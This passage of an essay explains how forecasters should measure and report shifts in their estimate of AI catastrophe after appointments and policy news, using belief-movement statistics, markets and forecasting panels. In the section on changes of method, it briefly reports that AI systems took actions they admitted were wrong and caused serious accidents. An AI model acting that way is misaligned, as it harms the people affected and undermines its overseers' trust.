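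The Commerce Secretary could appoint Christiano without a Senate vote. For jobs that require one, a forecaster may get the news in four stages, each needing its own q: a rumour, a nomination, a confirmation and the official's first use of the job's powers.

In an example with invented figures, an official would lower the risk by 2 points by using a new power to stop a dangerous training run, and would not affect the risk in any other way. The forecaster first gives a 20% chance that the president nominates this person, an 80% chance that the Senate confirms them if nominated, and a 25% chance that they use the power within a year if confirmed. A rumour then raises the chance of nomination to 70%.

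| Latest news | Expected reduction in risk | Shift justified by this news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 points | |
| Rumour | 0.28 points | −0.20 points |
| Nomination | 0.40 points | −0.12 points |
| Confirmation | 0.50 points | −0.10 points |
| First use of the power | 2.00 points | −1.50 points |

More than three-quarters of the total change comes when the official first uses the power, long after most people have stopped following the story. If the official has not used it by the end of the year, the forecaster should add back half a point, even if no headline prompts the update.

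An appointment usually provides evidence before it has any direct effect. The nomination reveals most of the information about the president's attitude, and a reliable rumour reveals it sooner. The confirmation vote is better evidence about senators. A forecaster who sharply lowers a risk estimate on the day of a nomination is therefore probably responding to what it reveals about the president, since the nominee has not yet taken office and may never do so.

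### A policy with a known date

The start of an important policy can bring little news, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, began to apply in 2025. The makers of the most advanced models must address several dangers, including loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). But the European Commission could not investigate companies, order corrective measures or impose fines under the general-purpose rules until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

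Suppose these powers lower existential risk by one percentage point, which would be a very large effect. A forecaster who was 97% sure in July 2026 that the powers would begin on schedule should have lowered their estimate by 0.03 points on 2 August. The forecaster should have subtracted the other 0.97 points earlier, as the law moved towards adoption and the start date approached. Some of the reduction in risk itself may also have come early, because companies that expect fines have a reason to comply before anyone can impose them.

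A start date set in law can still change. In August 2025, Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* listed the rules for high-risk AI systems as also due on 2 August 2026. That November the Commission proposed delaying them, and they will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposal did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. So a forecaster who in mid-2025 gave the rules and the powers the same odds of starting on time should have given them different odds well before August 2026.

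It was still uncertain whether the Commission would use its powers. Lawfare cited a report that found the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for the work. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned model safety and security, and the recipients reportedly included the developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

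These requests were better evidence about enforcement than the start date. But such requests come before formal proceedings and may lead to nothing. A forecaster who thinks the law will reduce existential risk mainly by forcing a company to fix a dangerous model should wait for such an order before making most of the update.

### Working out q afterwards

Most people do not record how likely they think an appointment is before it happens. Afterward, hindsight bias makes it seem more predictable than it was. If the forecaster in the running example gave the appointment a 30% chance but now remembers giving it 60%, the justified fall appears to be 0.66 points instead of 1.15. Critics who say that "everyone knew" are often making this mistake. People defending a large reported shift are tempted to make the opposite mistake and remember being more surprised than they were.

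The best evidence of what someone expected is a note they wrote before the news, even if it gives no number. Someone who wrote in an email that the president would never pick a safety researcher probably did not have a q of 60%.

Dated press reports are the next best source. It is better to search for everything written about the vacancy in the weeks before the announcement than to search for the appointee's name, because a search by name will find the reports that were right and miss those that named other people. If reporters named four favourites and seemed equally confident in each, q was probably no higher than 25%. If a single report said that someone was about to be appointed, one can check how often similar reports by the same outlet came true.

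If there was a betting market on who would get the job, its price is a rough estimate of the public's q. The price just before the official announcement already reflects any leaks, so measuring the effect of the whole appointment requires an earlier price.

Sometimes q can be estimated without a direct market. If a leak and an announcement both moved the same forecast, and nobody had expected the appointment before the leak, then q after the leak was the leak's share of the total movement. In the running example this gives 0.84 / 1.33, or 63%. The true figure was 70%. The estimate is too low because the forecaster had already given the appointment a 19% chance before the leak.

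A rough estimate of q is often good enough when the news was surprising. Whether q was 1% or 10%, the announcement justified a shift of at least 90% of D. Small differences in q matter much more for expected news, because the justified shift is ten times as large when q is 90% as when it is 99%. If the evidence only places q between 20% and 60%, the forecaster can report a range, which in the running example is a fall of 0.66 to 1.31 points.

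### An appointment the forecaster never considered

Someone who had never thought about an appointment has no q to recover, but setting q to zero and claiming the whole of D could overstate the change, because they may have expected something similar. A person who had not heard of Christiano in early 2024 could still have known that the new institute would need someone to run its safety work, and that many of the qualified people would share his concerns. If they gave a 60% chance to the institute hiring someone with similar views and abilities, and thought any such person would have about the same effect, then the appointment justified moving their estimate by only 40% of D, even though his name was a complete surprise.

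Sometimes the whole category is new, for instance when a government creates an office with powers that nobody had proposed. The forecaster then has to estimate what probability they would have given the decision the day before, and hindsight distorts such estimates. A friend who follows the subject but has not seen the news can help. The forecaster can give the friend a list of possible decisions, including the real one, and ask for a probability for each. These probabilities reflect the friend's expectations rather than the forecaster's, but hindsight has not affected them.

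A forecaster who had not imagined this good decision had probably failed to imagine some bad ones too, and their old estimate should have allowed for both. If the surprises are consistently good, the estimate was probably too pessimistic about governments in general. The forecaster should correct that directly instead of attributing the whole correction to the latest official.

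## Checking a forecaster's reported shifts for overreaction

A long series of shifts is harder to defend than a single shift, because a forecaster can justify almost any single shift by choosing convenient figures for how surprising the news was and how much it revealed. Someone might lower their P(doom) by five points when a safety researcher gets a government job, raise it by five when a company releases an alarming model, and lower it by five after a summit. If all this news is informative, they should gradually become more certain about whether the catastrophe will happen. If they are still moving between the same two figures years later, most of those shifts were probably too large.

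### How far a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into an exact rule. They define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast over time. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast, so it is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty over that period.

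The proof is short. If a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster already knows p, so the first factor on the right is a fixed number. Conservation of expected evidence requires the possible values of p′ to average to p, so the second factor is zero on average. This holds for every step, and adding the steps gives the rule for any period.

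For example, suppose an observer forecasts the chance that two fair coins, flipped in turn, both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of these two movements is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

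Because no uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, the squared shifts in a forecaster's estimate should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is their first forecast. For a first forecast of 10%, that total is 0.09. A five-point shift adds 0.05², or 0.0025, so the expected total is equivalent to 36 such shifts.

| First forecast | Lifetime allowance | Five-point shifts | One-point shifts |
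|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 19 | 475 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36 | 900 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 84 | 2,100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 | 2,500 |

One five-point shift is therefore not irrational in itself. But the allowance has to cover every kind of news, including new models, accidents, wars, research results and elections, as well as the final outcome. A forecaster at 10% who can think of a hundred future events at least as important as the appointment should not use a thirty-sixth of the allowance on it.

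Because shifts are squared, large ones use up disproportionately more of a forecaster's allowance. The forum user who went from 30% to 25% in 2023 used about 1% of their allowance, while the one who went from 85% to 70% used 18%.

These averages cover all possible histories, which vary widely. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and moves up or down by five points, with equal probability, until reaching 0% or 100%. This takes 36 steps on average, but half of such forecasters reach 0% within eight. The average is 132 steps for histories that end in catastrophe and about 25 for those that end in survival. Because only survivors can count the steps, 25 is the better figure to compare with a real record.

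### Testing real forecasts

The rule applies to any period, so one can use it to check forecasts of human extinction without waiting for the outcome. With enough forecasts, one can divide the total movement by the total reduction in uncertainty. A rational forecaster's ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio above 1 means too much movement.

Augenblick and Rabin ran this test on 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20, so the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Random reporting errors could explain this only if they were very large. Someone who believed an event had a 50% chance would have had to report figures with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

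This sort of excess is avoidable. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the ratio was 1.05, and it fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. An algorithm's estimates of each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little, with a ratio of 0.93.

The volunteers' tendency to move too much was also fairly stable. The correlation between a person's excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.23 overall, and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. Hardly anyone publishes enough P(doom) figures to test, but some forecasters have long records on questions such as elections and treaties. If a forecaster usually overreacts to news about those, a reader has some reason to discount their P(doom) shifts too, though nobody has shown that the habit carries over to existential risk.

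A single person's P(doom) record would have to be extremely volatile to fail the test by itself. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for someone who starts at 10%, rational updating has less than a 5% chance of producing a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 1.64. Reaching that level would take 656 five-point shifts, or one a week for more than twelve years. They think the true cut-offs are considerably lower than the ones they can prove. For their main test, which pools many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 1,200 five-point shifts.

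Repeated swings between the same two figures are easier to catch, and a forum commenter worked out how likely they can be. A rational forecaster at 10% has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 15%, because otherwise their expected future estimate would be above 10%. From 15%, the chance of ever returning to 10% is at most 17 in 18. A full round trip therefore has a probability of at most 63%, and seven round trips have a probability of at most 4%. The person checking has to choose the two figures before looking at the record, since almost any fluctuating estimate crosses some pair of levels several times.

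Passing these tests is only weak evidence of good judgement. A forecaster who ignores all the news passes until the outcome arrives, because their forecasts show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster who updates consistently within a completely mistaken picture of the world also passes until then. The ratio test also misses every error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

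A forecaster can also fail the test without overreacting, because random error in their reports adds twice its variance to the expected movement at each update. An error with a standard deviation of three points adds 0.0018 per update, so fifty updates use up the whole allowance of someone at 10% even if they learn nothing. Christiano's example of saying 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after has a movement of 0.13, more than half the lifetime allowance of someone at 50%. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if such swings are real changes in belief, they count as a departure from rational updating and the test correctly detects them.

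### How often a rational estimate can change

A good forecaster may still change their estimate often if most of the changes are small. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa makes this case in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A P(doom) that starts at 50% and moves in one-point steps takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice because some events move the estimate a lot, leaving room for fewer small changes. He guessed that an ideal market price for doom would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

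Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, replied with a model that has almost no such weeks. Suppose someone gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over ten years, and the only evidence they get is whether it has happened yet. Each week that it doesn't happen, their estimate falls by about a tenth of a point. The estimate moves by more than a point only in the week doom happens, and there is a 50% chance that it never does.

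Both models satisfy Augenblick and Rabin's rule. In Kwa's, the squares of thousands of small changes add up to 0.25, while in Chan's, nearly all of the expected movement comes from one possible jump at the end. The rule limits the sum of the squared changes, so forecasters can't use it to work out how many changes to make until they specify how the evidence will arrive.

Kwa and Chan then discussed this and agreed that some reasonable models produce a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They also agreed that many weeks will still have a one-point change even if occasional ten-point events account for up to half of the variance, and that Chan's model almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster, who would find some evidence along the way. Kwa thought frequent small changes were reasonable for AI. Chan was unsure this was true for most people, but found it plausible for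 those who learn a lot about AI in a typical week.

They also agreed that nobody should try to change their forecast by one point every week, because fixating on individual news articles is the wrong way to approach it. Other readers doubted that beliefs about doom would resemble a random walk, and expected long quiet periods with sudden jumps. Kwa answered that the stock market also has jumps, yet often moves by 1% in a week.

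For a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction by the end of 2050 at 10%, the allowance of 900 one-point shifts is enough for one shift in about five of every seven weeks until then. Moving the estimate by a point after an appointment can therefore be rational if the appointment was among the more important news that week. A five-point shift uses as much of the allowance as 25 one-point shifts, which would take about eight months at that rate.

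One reader of the exchange noticed that their P(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. They calculated that someone at 50% should make a shift that large about ten times a year if the question will be settled within ten years, and concluded that they were updating too much. They thought the main cause was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. By the same calculation, someone starting at 10% should make fewer than four such shifts a year.

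### Changes a forecaster can see coming

Many people become more worried about AI each time a company releases a better model, even when they expected the improvement. A researcher who studies AI risk thinks this often happens because people accept a prediction intellectually but don't feel it until it comes true. In 2021, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability that the dangerous kind of system would exist by then at 65%. Together, these implied a risk of only about 8% if people built such systems. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

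He derives a limit from the same mathematics. A rational forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will one day be x times as high. Someone whose estimate is 5% should therefore give at most a 1 in 2 chance of it ever reaching 10%, and at most a 1 in 10 chance of it ever reaching 50%. If they expect their estimate to be higher on average in five years, they should raise it now.

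This exercise also works for good news. Before any appointment is made, a forecaster can imagine reading that the government has put a safety researcher in charge of AI policy. If they expect the headline to lower their P(doom) by five points, and they think such an appointment is likely within a few years, their current estimate should already include most of that drop. If subtracting five points today seems far too much, it would also be too much on the day of the announcement.

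Shifts in a predictable direction can be rational. In the researcher's example, a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A tenth of such waterfalls are deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passengers have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one and dropping it to zero. They should expect to become more worried, but the average of their possible estimates, weighted by probability, is still 8%. Likewise, a P(doom) can rationally creep upwards for years if each year without a solution to AI safety makes one slightly less likely and finding one would sharply lower the estimate.

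For this reason, *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* warns against telling people whose estimates have moved steadily in one direction to jump straight to where the trend seems to be heading. A commenter adds that the trend may already have gone too far. Someone who hears several acquaintances announce a change of mind may update each time, even though they are all relying on the same evidence. If ten people lower their P(doom) because of the same official's appointment, an eleventh who adjusts separately for each of them is counting that appointment ten times.

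### Overreaction to weak evidence

An appointment is usually weak evidence about whether humanity will survive, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) tested this in an online experiment with 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks, green or purple, with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. They saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and then estimated the chance that the deck was green.

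The decks provided sixteen strengths of evidence, with the correct answer for the likelier deck ranging from just over 50% to about 95%. When the correct answer was below 60%, participants' answers were too extreme, and they treated the very weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. When the correct answer was above about 67%, they didn't move far enough. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

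Earlier experiments had mostly found that people react too little to evidence. Augenblick and colleagues explain that those experiments rarely used weak evidence. In a survey of 21 papers with the same basic design, none had tested evidence that would justify an answer below 60%.

They also fitted a formula to the results. If S is the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people on average react as if that logarithm were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table extrapolates this formula to a forecaster whose P(doom) is 10%, whereas the participants all started from 50%. The likelihood ratio in the table compares survival directly with catastrophe.

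| True likelihood ratio | Justified fall | Ratio people react to | Resulting fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.18 points | 1.05 | 0.39 points |
| 1.05 | 0.43 points | 1.09 | 0.77 points |
| 1.33 | 2.3 points | 1.40 | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 7.3 points | 3.1 | 6.5 points |

In the earlier example of an adviser who does nothing, the appointment quadrupled the odds that the government was serious, but it was much weaker evidence about survival, with a ratio of about 1.16. Under the formula, the forecaster would lower their estimate from 10.8% to about 9.0%, a fall of 1.8 points instead of 1.3.

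This bias is too small to account for a five-point fall on its own. Someone who moves from 10% to 5% is reacting as if the ratio were 2.1, and by this formula they would do that only if the true ratio were about 2.2. The experiment can explain why someone doubles a shift of a fifth of a point, but a five-point fall is 25 times that shift.

Augenblick and colleagues also found the effect outside the laboratory, in more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and in options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and each piece of news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was close. In the version published in 2025, Augenblick and colleagues report the same pattern in a more naturalistic experiment. A forecast about 2050 is very far from its outcome, so it should be among the most prone to overreaction.

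Whether people overreact also depends on what they are estimating. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants reacted too little when judging which hidden state was true, and too much when revising forecasts of future outcomes. If this applies to appointments, a forecaster could react too little when judging whether the government is serious and still change their P(doom) too much. Estimating first how far the appointment should shift their belief that the government is serious, and then how far that should shift their P(doom), may reduce both errors.

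Attention may also contribute to overreaction. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which people simplify a complicated situation by focusing on whatever stands out. It predicts overreaction in complex settings with noisy evidence. That description fits AI policy fairly well, and a named official stands out more than a gradual change in a regulator's budget.

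Forecasters who give too little weight to what they already believed, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect, can overreact more than those who exaggerate new evidence. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forecaster who shrank the logarithm of their old odds by 5% at each update had 14% too much movement. Shrinking it by 25% produced 144% too much, whereas exaggerating new evidence by 25% produced only 27% too much. A person who remembers that they said 10% but not why may therefore struggle to judge how much an appointment should change that estimate.

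### Big announcements from small changes

Rounding turns a few small changes into large ones and hides the rest. Suppose a hundred forecasters always report P(doom) to the nearest five points, and an appointment gives each of them a good reason to lower it by a quarter of a point. If their exact estimates are evenly spread, about five of them will cross a rounding boundary, for instance from 12.6% to 12.35%, and report a fall from 15% to 10%. The other 95 will report no change. The average reported fall is correct, but each of the five reports a fall twenty times larger than the real one.

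The best forecasters seem to avoid such coarse steps. Kwa and Chan agreed that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these into larger, rarer ones makes their forecasts on near-term questions less accurate. Kwa said Chan had told him that superforecasters in studies by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, tended to move by one or two points a week and became more accurate by doing so. Near-term questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such feedback about extinction, so decimals may add very little information about the level of a P(doom). They can still help describe a change in it, if the forecaster uses the same method to produce the figures before and after.

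### Separating news from a change of method

The movement rule assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, but people find mistakes and think of new arguments. Someone who discovers that they multiplied two numbers wrongly should correct the result at once, however large the change. The researcher who had said 5% in 2021 recommends admitting the mistake in such cases rather than keeping an old figure out of loyalty to it. But the forecaster should not then attribute the change to that week's news.

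The writer whose P(doom) rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly through a change of method, published enough detail to measure each part of the rise. Applying the old discount and the new weighted average to both the old and new inside views gives four results. The new method uses the same superforecaster figure for both inside views.

| Method | Old inside view (37.5%) | New inside view (42.22%) |
|---|---|---|
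| Old discount | 3.38% | about 4.1% |
| New weighted average | 15.5% | 17.42% |

The year's changes to the inside view raised the estimate by 0.7 points under the old method and by 1.9 under the new one. The change of method raised it by 12 to 13 points. The exact split depends on which change is counted first, so it is best reported as a range.

Even the smaller part included both good and bad news. AI systems had taken actions that they admitted were wrong, which made the writer doubt that intelligence leads to moral goodness. But several serious accidents had stopped short of catastrophe and drawn attention from companies and governments, which made the writer more hopeful that people would notice dangerous AI in time. A public official's appointment would belong to this second consideration, along with everything else governments had done that year.

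News and changes in method are not always easy to separate. The old discount had relied partly on the apparent calm of people inside AI companies and governments. The writer dropped it partly after rethinking, because trusting that calm had been naive, and partly in response to news, because many of those people had since begun to warn about the danger.

A forecaster's choice of method can easily change an estimate more than an appointment does. The writer had given superforecasters 80% weight the year before, and called the new 60% weight largely arbitrary. Keeping the weight at 80% would have produced a weighted average of 9.1%, about eight points lower than with 60%. The earlier calculation's generous estimate of an official's effect, a 0.42-point reduction in risk, is about a twentieth of that difference.

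### Reporting a shift

To measure how far an appointment moved their estimate, a forecaster can first make a new estimate without looking at the old one. In the same sitting and with the same method, they then make a second estimate as if the appointment had not been announced and they had heard nothing new about it. The difference between these two estimates is the shift due to the news. Any difference between the second estimate and their last published one comes from other events, the passage of time, a change of method or noise.

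They should then write down the reason for each part. A line such as "the appointment makes me think the government is more likely to test new models" is enough, since the main purpose is to keep them from counting the same reason again when the government announces the tests. The notes also help them remember the reasons for their old estimate.

To measure their own noise, forecasters can make the same estimate on several days when nothing relevant has happened, without checking their previous answers. If the standard deviation of these answers is two points, the difference between two separate estimates has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. To detect a shift of 0.4 points reliably by comparing averages, the forecaster would need about 400 independent answers before the news and 400 after it. Making the before and after estimates in one sitting removes some of this noise, but repeating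 the pair on another day can show whether even the direction of the shift stays the same.

If the shift is smaller than the noise, the forecaster should report "no visible change". With invented figures, an entry might read:

> 12 May. The president has appointed A as AI adviser. I now put the chance of extinction by the end of 2050 at 11%, and I would say the same if I had not heard about A. In April I said 10%, but I have since decided I was giving too much weight to one survey, which accounts for the extra point. My answers usually vary by about two percentage points, so there is no visible change from the appointment. A separate calculation suggests that A lowers the risk by 0.01 to 0.4 points.

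The calculation in the last sentence matters because "no visible change" does not mean no effect.

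## Comparing a claimed shift with markets and forecasting panels

If an appointment gives one forecaster good reason to lower their P(doom) by five points, it should usually move other well-informed people's estimates too. Some may have started from different estimates or already expected the appointment, but it would be odd if hardly anybody else changed their mind. Markets and forecasting panels record many people's estimates before and after an announcement, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on the forecaster's own notes.

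### Running an event study on forecasts

The kind of event study that measured the market's reaction to Geithner also works for forecasts. The researcher checks whether a forecast changed by an unusual amount around the announcement.

As with betting prices, the starting figure has to predate the first leak, which for Christiano's appointment was the March report. News of product launches can leak too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) notes that a prediction market on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move four days before the release.

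Deciding when the window should end is harder, because a short one misses people who update slowly and a long one lets in unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around the release dates of major AI models and tried two windows. Interest rates fell in both. After a correction for testing many bonds, the fall was statistically significant for the window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04) but not for the window of 30 (p = 0.13). A researcher who picks the window after seeing the data can often get the answer they prefer.

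Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to find out what counts as unusual. The same method works for a single forecast. Suppose a forecast of AI extinction risk drops from 6% to 5.5% in the four weeks around an appointment. If it fell by at least half a percentage point in a fifth of all other four-week periods, the drop is too common to need an explanation.

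The researcher should also list other events in the window. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse could easily have moved bond prices more than the model did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore checked whether their result held when they dropped any one, two or three of the dates. That check needs several dates, so it can't be used for a single appointment, but a comparison forecast helps. If the same website's forecast of extinction from pandemics fell by half a point in the same four weeks, the cause is probably something other than the appointment, such as a change in who was forecasting.

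Andrews and Farboodi could also average over 30 release dates, which cancels out much of the noise. A single appointment can't be averaged this way. If the forecast normally varies by a point over four weeks, a five-point effect would be noticeable, but the generous estimate of 0.42 points couldn't be distinguished from normal variation.

### A quick look at Metaculus

One forum user made a rough comparison of this kind after the US and UK governments announced AI safety measures. The user had expected the risk to fall noticeably, and checked four questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. More than a week after the announcements, none of the forecasts had dropped significantly, and if anything they showed a higher risk. The user concluded that their enthusiasm had followed the amount of press coverage more closely than any change in the risk.

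The user had only glanced at the ends of the graphs, which were too coarse to show daily changes, and warned people not to base big decisions on the result. Someone replied that the user should trust the first reaction more and Metaculus less, and offered several reasons why the forecasts might not have moved:

- The forecasters needed more time. Andrews and Farboodi also expect Metaculus to react more slowly than financial markets, since nobody is betting money on it.
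- They had already expected governments to act.
- New and more pessimistic people had joined and cancelled out the fall.
- The exact wording of the questions prevented optimists from lowering their answers.

Most of these explanations can be tested. If the forecasters were slow, the fall should show up a few months later. Comparing only the people who forecast both before and after the news rules out the effect of newcomers. If forecasters had expected governments to act, the user could still have been right to update, but had no reason to think anyone else should.

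### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Prices can also move a lot and then move back. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* looked at what happened to Anthropic's expected value after the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm. Many people saw this as an attempt to punish or even destroy the company.

Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded, but there was a contract designed to track what the company would be worth once they were. The valuation it implied fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion a day or two later. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would be valued at $500 billion or more in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%.

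Astral Codex Ten interprets both contracts as showing no effect. That fits the first contract, but the second was down 14 points on the first day and still down seven a few days later, so the size of the effect depends on when it is measured.

There were good reasons for a recovery. Traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from the data centres it depends on. Anthropic said the law stopped contractors only from using its products in their military work, and most lawyers who commented agreed. On that reading, the company might lose about a tenth of its business. The dispute was also good publicity, and Anthropic's app rose from 120th place in Apple's store in January to first.

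A small net effect can therefore hide a real loss and a real gain. The case also concerns one company's value over a few months, which is very different from existential risk. Forecasters can use it mainly as a warning against announcing a new P(doom) on the day of a dramatic decision, before anyone has worked out its legal effect.

### Why extinction is hard to bet on

Comparing the market price of human extinction before and after an appointment would not reliably measure the change in risk, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A contract that pays $1 if humans are extinct by the end of 2050 is worthless to hold until then, however likely extinction is. A trader might hope to sell it earlier, but the price would then depend on guesses about later buyers.

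Bets on human survival don't help estimate the chance of extinction. Suppose one contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if humanity has survived, and a perfectly safe bond pays $1 on the same day regardless. The two pay the same amount in every future where anyone is alive to spend the money, so they should cost the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. Andrews and Farboodi give the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value.

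Markets on disasters that people would survive avoid this problem, but they still take decades to pay. Suppose a contract on a world war before 2050 costs 30 cents when its fair value is 25. A bet against the war costs 70 cents and is worth 75. The expected profit is 7% over 24 years, or about 0.3% a year, far less than a savings account would pay. Few people will tie up their money for that return to correct a five-point error, and with so little trading, one enthusiastic buyer can move the price.

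### Interest rates

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so if enough investors came to believe that AI might kill everyone, they would save less and interest rates would rise. But rates should also rise if investors expect AI to make everybody rich, because people who expect to be wealthy later have less need to save now. Greater uncertainty about the future pushes rates down, because nervous people save more.

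The movement to look for in interest rates depends on the size of the claimed shift and on investors' starting estimate of the risk. Suppose investors spread the risk of extinction evenly over the 24 years to 2050, and each extra percentage point of annual risk adds about a point to interest rates. If they all lowered their estimate from 30% to 25%, long-term rates would fall by about 29 basis points, which would be easy to see. A fall of 0.42 points in the risk would lower rates by about 2.5 basis points, roughly the size of the moves in government bonds after Warsh's nomination. If investors had put the risk at only 1% to begin with, removing it completely would lower rates by just four basis points. A flat bond market after an appointment is therefore decent evidence that investors don't share the forecaster's view, but it doesn't show whether they think the risk never existed or that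 the official won't change it.

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Interest rates on long-term government bonds fell around these dates, by more than ten basis points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases where Metaculus users moved their forecasts of general AI to earlier dates. Rates did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13.

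This is the opposite of what one would expect if faster AI progress made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of riches. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either the annual probability of an extreme outcome (doom or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points or expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points.

If the first reading were right, thirty releases would have lowered the annual probability by about three points in total, so it must have been at least 3% in 2022. At that rate, the chance of doom or abundance within 25 years would be more than even, and few people think investors believed anything like that. Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary long-term bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same dates. By the rule about price ratios, a change in the chance of extinction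 can't explain this on its own.

Other economists have offered explanations that don't involve catastrophe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron doubt that investors were lowering their expectations of growth. Kung and others have suggested that good news about AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer and lowers the interest it pays. AI profits might also go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would lower interest rates too.

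Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, to the mostly closed ones in the original study. Rates fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly ten around the typical open one, so the overall effect was about zero. He also found no meaningful difference in rate movements between releases that brought forward the Metaculus date and those that pushed it back. Economists disagree about how to interpret bond movements around 30 or more AI releases, so it would be rash to infer a change in existential risk from how bonds moved after one appointment.

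### What a panel expected policies to do

Another approach is to ask people directly how much a policy would change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were AI safety researchers or others worried about AI.

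Sceptical and worried participants debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. With the organisers, they proposed about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. For the most promising questions, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the participants' risk estimates would be if it didn't.

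In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median estimate among the worried participants fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those cited the response of policymakers or the public. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%. The last said they had not really included regulation in their original model, so part of that fall came from a change of method. All three were reacting to a broad change in attitudes after the release of GPT-4, or to regulation they now thought likely, and two of them moved by five points or less.

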